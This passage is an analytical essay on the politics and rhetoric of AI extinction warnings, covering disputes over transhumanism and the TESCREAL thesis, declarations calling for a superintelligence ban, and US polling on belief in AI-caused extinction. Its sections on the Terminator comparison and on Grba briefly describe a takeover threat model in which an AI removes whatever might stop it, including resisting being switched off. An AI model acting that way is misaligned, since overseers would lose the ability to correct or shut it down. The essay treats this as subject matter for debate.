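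The chapter offers several explanations. AI researchers and investors stand to gain money and glory, and scientists in a young field are usually too optimistic. As Ethics Unwrapped reads the chapter, it is also much easier to picture a rival company winning than a takeover by a machine that does not exist yet. Ethics Unwrapped accepted these explanations and added two more pressures: reluctance to abandon a project after spending billions on it, and the fear of missing out, which it took from a newspaper interview with Oren Etzioni.

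Ethics Unwrapped took no position on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, noting that highly qualified experts disagreed. It found the book's speculative arguments hard to assess because they were often presented as parables and science fiction. But it agreed that psychological pressures were driving the industry "recklessly forward", and it was less hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone could stop it.

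These two judgements are compatible, because it can be reckless to go ahead while experts disagree about whether everyone will die. But a list of biases can only explain why people might ignore a real danger. It can't show that the danger is real, because people would have the same biases if the warning were false. People who give warnings have biases too, as Alexander admits when he imagines a sceptic telling him that every twenty-something needs a crusade to save the world and that he happened to find AI at that age.

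In the online supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, address people who fear extinction but prefer to talk about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. They give four reasons against this:

- Listeners notice. Arguments that the speaker thinks secondary tend to sound "off", and the speaker loses credibility.
- It is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence.
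- A remedy for deepfakes or even bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to lead people gently from familiar worries to the main one.

The third reason is the most persuasive, at least for anyone who shares their goals. The second rests mainly on private conversations. In one, dinner guests brought up terrorists who might use AI, and an elected official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving machines wiping humanity out, perhaps starting within three years. The official had clearly thought about the danger already, so the story is weak evidence of how frankness would affect someone who hadn't.

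### The Terminator comparison

In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed AI risk on the policy podcast *The Weeds*. The host, Matt Yglesias, played a clip from the film *Terminator 2* and asked whether the threat was real. Piper answered that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and that "crazy sci-fi" had done the cause some damage.

A writer called skluug objected on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that studies how to do the most good. skluug thought the honest answer to Yglesias was yes, because people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. In skluug's view, those two ideas explain both why the story works as fiction and why the danger is real.

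skluug went back to the script of The Terminator and found that Skynet, the military computer network in the films, attacks because it sees people as a threat, not because it hates them, as many people who work on AI risk complain. In the second film, it attacks after people try to switch it off. Safety researchers have a similar fear, that an AI with almost any goal will have a reason to remove whatever might stop it.

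skluug thought that most people who reject the comparison do so because they don't want to sound silly, and called this reasoning dishonest, though not deliberately so. In a good-faith discussion, people should care mainly about whether their message is true and not about its effect on the audience. The tactic was also short-sighted. The film sounds silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity, so a speaker who says "it's not like *Terminator*" and then describes a machine exterminating humanity will seem either confused or evasive.

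Several readers disagreed. One answered that busy people decide in moments whether an idea deserves their attention, before any good-faith discussion can begin. Mentioning a film about killer robots might end the conversation with an engineer or a policy adviser. A speaker could also stress the differences without lying, since whether one thing is "like" another is partly subjective. Others said the film wrongly leads people to picture gunfights with robots that humans can win. But one reader who often explained AI risk had found that the comparison made the danger feel more real to people and no less plausible.

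skluug later accepted that the charge of dishonesty had been too idealistic, but still preferred the film to Piper's own comparison, which was with the cigarette company Philip Morris. A tobacco company is a respectable thing to mention, but it doesn't suggest that everyone might die.

The readers were right that "Is it like *Terminator*?" has no simple, true answer. The best reply is probably close to skluug's first proposal, that the time travel is nonsense but the part about AI is a serious possibility. This is accurate and doesn't make the questioner feel stupid for asking. But it may be a mistake to bring up the comparison unprompted. Yampolskiy passes on advice, from research on teaching people about AI risk, to avoid overly vivid disaster scenarios, and to avoid science fiction unless it will interest the audience more than it damages the speaker's credibility.

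The exchange also shows that telling the truth and being effective conflict less often than skluug suggested. Speakers always have to choose which true things to say, and choosing the ones an audience will understand is honest unless they hide the concern that motivates them. A reasonable test is whether listeners would feel tricked if they later found out why the speaker had raised the subject.

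### How bluntly to state the odds

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) accuses many of his allies who understand the danger of being "too cowardly", especially in Washington. He is criticizing what they say rather than their manner, and he thinks it quite possible to state an alarming belief politely.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters to say plainly that AI threatened human extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. The legislature weakened it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a milder form. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, and that asking for annual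 reports in response to a threat of extinction looked "fishy". He admitted that the evidence couldn't settle the matter, since he and his friend had each read it as confirming what they already thought.

A commenter on the post asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill would only have objected more. The two sides were partly arguing about different goals. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version was less likely to pass but would do more good to the public conversation, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

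Soares's newer evidence was the advance praise for his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. This suggests politicians still expected to suffer for speaking openly. Another reader thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, in which case bluntness contributed little to the change.

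How blunt people want to be depends partly on how likely they think extinction is. Alexander contrasts MIRI, whose estimate he puts at around 95 to 99%, with moderates like himself, who might say 5, 15 or 30%. MIRI wants a ban on research that makes AI more capable, while the moderates want honest companies, better research and time to decide. He remarks that each side says what it honestly believes and also thinks its own message is better public relations. Both sides should be a little suspicious of their judgement about what persuades people, because it matches so conveniently what they already wanted to say.

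One of Soares's readers argued that someone who puts the risk at 25% can't honestly tell the public that the race to superintelligence "is ridiculous and should stop". Many ways of stopping it might leave the world worse off, just as Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's rule did not get the government they wanted. Another reader warned that people feel insulted when someone treats a contentious claim as obvious.

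Soares's best point is his objection to people who believe the danger is substantial but say that it deserves attention "even if" the chance is tiny. This misrepresents what they think, and another reader noted that it makes the whole case sound like a trick, since people are often told they must act on a remote possibility because the stakes are so high.

People can warn bluntly about extinction without being certain it will happen. Someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can say exactly that, and it is frightening enough. In another *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a sympathetic reviewer added one word to the book's claim, so that everyone "(probably)" dies. The warning is almost as strong, and the reviewer avoids claiming more confidence than he has.

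### Michael Anissimov and The New Atlantis

Michael Anissimov, who wrote the transhumanist blog *Accelerating Future*, had a long-running argument with a blog at The New Atlantis that criticised transhumanism. Charles Rubin, a contributor to that blog, described the movement in *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (2009) as seeking changes so radical that people might no longer be properly called human.

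Anissimov once wrote that he had found a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking, and he credited his opponents' blog and an essay by Rubin with prompting the thought. The New Atlantis welcomed this, calling it "encouraging" that he accepted some criticisms as valid and hoping that more of his "ideological comrades" would do the same. It also mocked his reasoning, picking out his complaint that the human body can't withstand rifle bullets. The useful news for his opponents was that a transhumanist had admitted to a problem, and The New Atlantis never told its readers what the problem was.

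Anissimov did no better when he spoke about existential risk. He once urged readers to give at least 5% of their income to reducing such risks, or to find a job doing so. A commenter compared him to Harold Camping, an American preacher known for predicting the end of the world. The New Atlantis was fairly kind about the appeal. The next day, however, when someone suggested there might be reasons to regulate AI research heavily, Anissimov replied that "Governments are not going to stop us". The blog accused him of "crusading totalitarianism". It had also published a post called "The Disinformation Campaign of Transhumanist 'Caution'", so even a careful transhumanist could expect some suspicion from it.

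Other critics were more generous. *The Unsustainable Autonomy of Reason*, published in the conservative religious magazine First Things, recommended "Problems of Transhumanism", a series by James Hughes, a technoprogressive at the IEET. The writer was "pleasantly shocked" and called the series "scrupulously fair". But the writer quoted a passage in which Hughes argued that reason undermines itself and needs outside support, a conclusion that suits a religious magazine.

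These were committed opponents, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the public or funders would respond. Anissimov and Hughes earned some respect from them by being open, but also gave them material to use against transhumanism. Anissimov's defiance of governments probably hurt him more than his candour did, because it made his concern about risk look insincere. One reader of The New Atlantis agreed with him that reducing existential risk was a worthy cause, but planned to donate to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity and the ETC Group because the reader thought the success of transhumanism would be almost as terrible as extinction.

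## How the link with transhumanism affects the standing of both sides

The New Atlantis treated a transhumanist's doubts about his own movement as a reason to distrust transhumanism. Other critics treat the transhumanism of people who warn about AI as a reason to distrust the warnings. If these critics are right about how the public reacts, transhumanism may be harming the warnings at least as much as the warnings harm transhumanism.

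The philosopher Émile Torres, who used to belong to the same circles, made this case against Yudkowsky and Soares in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres starts with Yudkowsky's failed predictions. In 1996, Yudkowsky predicted that the Singularity would come in 2021. He also predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, and that his institute would build a superintelligence around the same time.

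Torres mainly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of concealing their views. They tell readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. But in 2024 their institute, MIRI, wrote that failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday "would be tragic". Torres also thinks they use "extinction" in an unusual sense. If people created posthuman successors and then died out, most people today would say humanity had gone extinct, but someone who counts the successors as human would not. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky added that nobody faces that choice.

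Some of Torres's criticism is unfair. Torres writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence "as quickly as possible", although they are campaigning for a worldwide halt. Torres also quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky sees a case for letting living people refuse brain upgrades. MIRI published its long-term hopes, so they are not secret. Still, a reader who never wants anyone to build superintelligence might feel tricked on learning of those hopes after finishing the book. That is awkward for Soares, who accuses his allies of lacking the courage to say what they believe.

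Yudkowsky and Soares lost Torres's goodwill because of their transhumanism, but Torres still accepts most of their warning. Torres doubts that superintelligence is close but agrees that an uncontrolled one would probably kill everyone. Torres also thinks that nobody could ever control one, and so wants a permanent ban, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares ask for.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres's review applies a broader theory of "TESCREAL" that Torres developed with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, in Goertzel's modern version, adds the goals of settling space and re-engineering the universe. Rationalism is the community that grew around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think more clearly. Effective altruists try to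 do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously.

Gebru and Torres set out the theory in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, and Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They also argue that people in the AGI movement talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account.

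They explained their evidence at a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Much of it concerns people linked to several of the movements in the acronym. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism and was a close colleague of Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. His institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. Torres said they invented the acronym because listing all these connections for each person had made their article unmanageable.

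The texts overlap as well. Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term in reference to transhumanism, and Gebru found that one of the earliest books on AGI, from 2007, came from Goertzel, who hoped to create minds that were no longer human. Gebru also said that effective altruists had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. She had first encountered their ideas more than ten years earlier, when people in her field laughed at talk of AI killing everyone. The ideas bothered her much more once the same people were paying for a large part of AI research.

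The link with eugenics comes from transhumanism. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading figure in the British Eugenics Society. Torres distinguishes an older eugenics, which tried to control who had children, from a newer one that relies on technologies such as genetic engineering. Defenders of the newer kind call it "liberal" because individuals would choose for themselves, but Torres thinks that in practice it would restrict people's freedom.

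On this theory, people who warn about extinction and people who want to speed up AI belong to two schools of the same movement. They hope for the same future of digital minds, immortality and space settlement, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Yudkowsky described his quarrel with More, Sandberg and Vita-More similarly.

The theory works best as a history of that small group and fits later arrivals less well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists to warn about AI, made their names in neural networks and had no part in the Extropians' discussions. Gebru herself said at the event that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists do not have to be transhumanists. In notes to a simplified guide to the article, Globaia also cautions that not everyone linked with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working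 on AI do not know how close they are to the ideologies.

### Where an idea came from and whether it is true

Even a complete account of each side's links to transhumanism would not show whether AI is likely to kill everyone. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were both committed eugenicists. That is a good reason to be wary of what they wrote about race and breeding, but it does not make their statistics invalid. Similarly, to examine the argument that a machine with the wrong goal would remove whatever stood in its way, nobody needs to know who first made it. Torres examined this argument and mostly agreed with it.

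An idea's origins matter when listeners can't check the idea themselves. Most people can't judge a claim about how future AI will behave, so they have to decide whom to trust. It is reasonable for them to ask what the speaker hopes will happen, and they should ask the same of AI companies.

A term's origins can also affect its meaning. Bostrom's "existential risk" covers the risk of never becoming posthuman as well as the risk of extinction. A member of parliament who votes for money to "reduce existential risk" may believe that it is only for keeping people alive. Here the critics have found a problem in the idea itself, though people who warn about AI can easily avoid it by saying "extinction" when that is what they mean.

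Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, shows how the two kinds of criticism get mixed. Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, surveys speculation about AI and finds it full of science fiction, religious longing and business interests. He thinks many stories about superintelligence would lose nothing if the word "superintelligence" were replaced with "magic" or "deity". He also argues that talk of extinction helps the largest AI companies, because they can present themselves as the only ones responsible enough to hold a licence.

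Grba's evidence against Bostrom includes a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that white people were more intelligent than black people. Bostrom apologised in 2023, but Grba thought the apology inadequate. The email is a clear example of the movement's past damaging the reputation of someone who warns about AI, though it has no bearing on how a machine would behave.

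Grba's objection to the argument itself is weaker. He sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But in Bostrom's example of the mathematical problem, the machine takes over only as a means to the goal its makers set.

### Brennan's reply

The fullest answer to the TESCREAL theory is the writer Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that the label captures some shared beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of sick children. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from us should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious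 to a medieval peasant.

Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared assumptions, and writes as if anyone who accepts one ideology in the acronym accepts them all. An effective altruist may well worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Some effective altruists work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets.

Torres fears that people who believe in a future paradise will sacrifice those alive today to reach it. Brennan answers that effective altruists argue about such sacrifices in thought experiments but rarely act on them, and that most regard the extreme conclusions as paradoxes to be solved. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but doesn't explain how anyone could enforce it without threatening force. In January 2026, More made the same objection to Yudkowsky.

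Brennan is less clear about what the two sides disagree on. At one point Brennan calls the disagreement factual, saying that people who think AI may wipe us out within 30 years worry about AI, while others worry more about climate change. Near the end, Brennan contradicts this by writing that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. Torres's later review suggests that the second account is closer to the truth in Yudkowsky's case, since Torres shares much of his fear but hates the future he hopes for.

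If the transhumanist label sticks, someone who doesn't share transhumanist aims, such as greatly extending human life, may have to answer for them before anyone will listen to a warning about AI. Neither Brennan nor Torres measures how often that happens.

### Did the warnings make transhumanism respectable?

Mollie Gleiberman (2023), then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism" in *Effective Altruism* and thinks that talk of extinction was an important part of the disguise. This is almost the reverse of the objection that began this dispute, which assumes that warnings frighten people away from transhumanism.

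Her account begins with the effort in the late 1990s to distance transhumanism from the Extropians and make it respectable. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document by James Hughes, the technoprogressive at the IEET. Hughes advised transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and back government action to make new technologies safe, effective and fairly shared, arguing that this would win them more public and political support.

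According to Gleiberman, transhumanists went on to present their aims as a humanitarian project in two ways. One was to stress the lives that new technology would save, as when the campaigner Aubrey de Grey argued that curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the hungry. The other was to stress the danger that the same technology might end humanity. She thinks the second worked better because an advocate who admits the worst about a technology in advance is hard to accuse of blind optimism, an effect she calls inoculation. The advocate also gets to define the problem, and usually proposes building the technology safely rather than not building it.

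Effective altruism then supplied the audience. Newcomers learned about cheap ways to save lives in poor countries, and those who became more involved heard that people in the distant future were more numerous than today's poor and had even less of a voice. Gleiberman argues that donors who joined to pay for mosquito nets might in this way end up funding research on AI.

Gleiberman supports this by citing grants from Open Philanthropy, then effective altruism's largest funder. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT and started an industry-wide race. It also gave more than $8 million to research on reversing ageing and almost $3 million to an MIT laboratory that maps brains, work she describes as the first step towards digital minds.

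The OpenAI grant is strong evidence that worry about AI can speed up its development. Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan had a similar effect. The money for research on ageing helped a transhumanist cause, but Gleiberman does not show that anyone gave it because of extinction warnings. A funder may simply want both to cure ageing and to prevent disasters.

Another problem with the idea of inoculation is that it treats a transhumanist's warnings about AGI as advocacy in disguise, while also counting their praise as advocacy. This makes it hard to see what a sincere warning would look like. The best test of sincerity is probably whether people will support a measure that defeats their supposed aim. In April 2023 Gleiberman could write that effective altruists thought banning superintelligent AI was wrong-headed. MIRI has since asked for a halt to AI development, which is hard to explain as promotion,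 even if MIRI hopes the halt will one day end.

Yudkowsky's change of mind doesn't fit the theory well either, since he gave up years of work on AGI. But Gleiberman's argument doesn't require every individual to have been scheming. Warnings could have made transhumanist ideas respectable even if the people who issued them thought only about survival. In that case, Goertzel and More would have less reason to complain than they think.

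### Becker's book and a transhumanist's answer

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacked the whole set of ideas, including space settlement, superintelligence and the study of existential risk. He argued that humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions, and wrote scornfully of Silicon Valley's leaders and "their kept futurists".

Milan Ćirković (2026), an astronomer in Belgrade, replied in *The penalty of Adams*, published in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. He once edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, so he was defending his own field. His main point is that no future, whether Becker's or a transhumanist's, is possible unless people first manage the risks of extinction.

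He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. This charge is weak, because someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can consistently want to regulate attempts to build it. A company that tried to build a perpetual motion machine would fail, but it could still cheat its investors and pollute a river.

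Ćirković calls the idea that AI will exterminate us "unsupported nonsense" and "potentially very dangerous crying wolf", with Yudkowsky and Soares as his example. He thinks it rests on a mistake about evolution, because new forms of life need not wipe out older ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and birds and lizards survived the rise of mammals. He also cites Robin Hanson's argument that human-level AIs would be our descendants, not an invading species.

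These examples show that older forms of life can survive, but many species have died out, including all other human species. Yudkowsky and Soares also base their argument on people not knowing how to give a machine the goals they intend, rather than on evolutionary progress, so the survival of bacteria does not rebut it.

A transhumanist was still making the false-alarm objection in 2026, in an essay about why people dislike transhumanism. He blames that dislike mainly on left-wing academics and hatred of Silicon Valley's billionaires, rather than on the warnings. He writes that this new opposition makes acceptance of transhumanism "more fraught with danger than at any previous time", while the old opposition, from conservative thinkers such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, is mostly over. His tone is too angry for him to be a reliable guide to his opponents' motives, but his choice of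 whom to blame is still informative because he had every reason to blame people who raise false alarms about AI.

Max More's complaints support the same conclusion. In September 2025 he published "More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism", a post aimed at the journalist Matt Taibbi and the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty. The day before, Racket News had published *On the "Ersatz Religion" of Transhumanism* (2025), an interview in which Kheriaty called the movement a substitute religion. The interview did mention people falling in love with AIs, but when Kheriaty explained what transhumanists want, he talked about remaking human nature through medicine and editing genes to extend life. Taibbi brought up Bostrom for his writing about "personality pills", not for his warnings.

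In *Distorting Transhumanism at Meridian Magazine* (2025), another transhumanist objected to a religious magazine's attack on transhumanism. The magazine's writer was concerned about gender, and her main targets were Martine Rothblatt, who is transgender, and the futurist FM-2030, who favoured androgyny. These are only a few disputes, but they suggest that plenty of people would dislike transhumanism even if nobody had warned about AI.

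### Bannon, bishops and the Statement on Superintelligence

Opponents of transhumanism can also be useful allies against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

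The institute's announcement, reposted the following spring as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the best-known signatories. They include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Among the religious signatories are the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist and a long-standing opponent of transhumanism, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. According to the Future of Life Institute, so did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

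*US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (Reuters, in The Star, 2025) presents Bannon's support for the ban as a possible sign of growing unease about AI on the populist right. People could sign the statement without fearing extinction. The note above it lists other concerns, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity, before it mentions extinction.

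Nothing in the statement would trouble most transhumanists who fear AI. It does not mention enhancement, and it praises AI tools that could bring "unprecedented health". Moore, the evangelical leader, wants such tools developed rapidly to cure diseases. Russell called the proposal a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Max More would presumably object that the statement's requirement for public support lets a majority decide whether he may use a technology that could save his life. Häggström demands majority consent, so he would probably see the requirement as the statement's best feature.

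### The "pro-human" declaration

The next document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was less comfortable for transhumanists. The same institute announced it in March, and about 900 named people and more than 300 organisations support it. Bannon and Bengio signed again, and so did Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes a coalition of faith groups, conservative media, trade unions and progressive campaigners.

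The declaration's preamble says that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Many transhumanists want to alter humanity but are horrified by the thought of replacing it, yet the declaration treats both as part of the same threat. It does not mention that some of the first people to warn about replacement belonged to that fringe.

The actual demands are much milder towards human enhancement. None of them would restrict gene editing, life extension or brain implants as such. Several would, however, restrict things that transhumanists have hoped for from machines:

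- The ban on developing superintelligence would end once there was scientific agreement and public support, as in the 2025 statement.
- A separate rule against AI that can improve itself without human control has no such conditions. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" of 2000 would remain forbidden however safe it became.
- AI systems could not become legal persons, and developers should not design systems that would deserve to be.

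The rule on personhood is hard to reconcile with the Transhumanist Declaration, which asks people to care about the well-being of artificial minds. Someone who takes that seriously might still welcome the second half of the rule, since a company that never creates a suffering machine cannot mistreat one. Anyone who shares Sandberg's hope of copying human brains into software would find the rule harder to accept. The declaration does not specify whether a copied person would count as an AI system.

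Campaigners have clear reasons to accept such allies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, as saying that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that the institute was spending $8 million on advertisements with the slogan "Protect What's Human". The institute also supported a project by the Institute for Security and Technology (2025) to help pastors and imams guide their communities on AI's risks.

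This is probably a good bargain for a transhumanist who thinks extinction is likely. Bannon's signature does no harm if it helps to keep everyone alive, and neither document forbids a cure for ageing. The bargain looks much worse to someone who thinks the danger is small, because they get the hostile preamble and very little in return. Bostrom's fear that a popular movement would stigmatise the idea of superintelligence also seems more realistic when the movement's slogan contrasts its members with people who want to alter humanity.

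If researchers ever learned to build superintelligence safely, Yudkowsky and Soares would want to build it, but their allies Torres and Bannon would not. Under the 2025 statement, the prohibition would stay in place until the public agreed to lift it. By then, the public would have heard for years that the people who wanted to lift it were against humanity.

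## What surveys show about public belief in AI extinction

Extinction warnings can scare people away from AI only if people hear and believe them. Pollsters have asked Americans about this many times, and at least a quarter say they expect AI to end the human race. Hardly any of those who do treat AI as a leading political issue.

The Argument, an American political magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. But only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

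About a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not list AI among their top two issues, and about 2% thought it likely and did list AI. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. These numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to rounding. Expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter considers it a top issue.

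### Why the polls disagree

Other pollsters have found that far more people believe in AI extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a survey by YouGov for Yahoo News, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers one by Public First for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the highest figure.

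| Survey | Sample | Question, in outline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
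| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could fairly call that a moderate risk, but would not call extinction likely. In the Politico poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity and 20% called the risk significant, so 37% saw more than a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered the same poll, but the question was about the size of the risk, not how people felt about it.

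Quinnipiac asked about feelings, and "concerned" is ambiguous. Some people may mean that they expect AI to threaten human survival. Others may mean that it would be dreadful if it did, even if they think the danger is remote.

YouGov found nearly twice as many believers as The Argument, a gap that is harder to explain. Some respondents may have taken "destroy humanity" to include a ruined civilisation with survivors, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to choose. The samples also differed, since one covered registered voters and the other all adults. None of the four questions, as reported, gave a deadline, so a person who expects extinction in 500 years could answer the same way as one who expects it by 2030.

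Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce the biggest majorities, because people often go along with a statement put to them. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. According to its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed. The question combined two claims, and neither mentioned extinction.

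In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI depended heavily on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure alone. To its credit, the institute published both, along with the full wording of its questions.

### The quarrel over Blue Rose

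Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, published the slide presentation *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* in 2026. It reports that 69% of Americans think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, and 17% think it would be mostly beneficial. That result appears to come from a January survey of 8,559 people, rather than a March survey of 6,594 people that concentrated on jobs.

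ITIF, the think tank that gives the Luddite Award, attacked the presentation in *Polling as Propaganda*. Its best objection is that the survey offered false choices. Blue Rose asked people whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or give those companies incentives to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. People chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, but neither option fit the view that AI will make workers richer. ITIF also points out that the last part of the presentation measures which videos about AI win votes for Democrats.

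ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It says Blue Rose primed people by telling them the economy is rigged. But Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in a separate survey in December 2025, so that question is unlikely to have influenced the answers about AI in January and March.

ITIF also dismisses the 69% as a response to a "science-fiction hypothetical", though several large companies are trying to build such a machine. It prefers another result, in which 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% pessimistic, and says this reflects what the public really thinks. It does not mention that when Blue Rose Research asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, so both sides chose the number that suited them. "Mostly harmful" can also mean many things besides extinction, so the 69% is weak evidence of how many people believe the warnings.

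### How people can expect extinction and not much care

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it affect their own lives. He compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. If he is right, opinion on AI could change quickly after a disaster, and earlier polls would not predict by how much.

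Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, found a similar gap in its tracking survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. 37% said they worried only a little about AI's impact on their lives and on society, and 19% said they didn't worry at all. Yet when about half of the sample rated statements on a scale from −3 to +3, they gave the view that AI poses significant danger an average of 1.2. People can agree that AI is dangerous when a survey presents the statement, but rarely think about it otherwise.

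An earlier study helps to explain what else is on their minds. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the reasons of those who disagreed:

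- 36% said other problems mattered more, especially climate change.
- 23.4% did not believe that AI would cause extinction.
- 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet.
- 8.8% thought people would keep it under control, and as many mentioned its benefits.
- 2.9% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

Some people gave more than one reason. One person wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".

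The largest group objected to how the risk was ranked, and many of them may have thought the danger was real. The 59% who agreed with the statement did not necessarily expect extinction, since a person could think that a 1% risk of it deserves to be a global priority.

AI also competes for public concern with problems that people already feel. In Blue Rose's polling, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities just before the midterm elections. A question that allows only two top issues, like The Argument's, misses any worry that a respondent ranks third.

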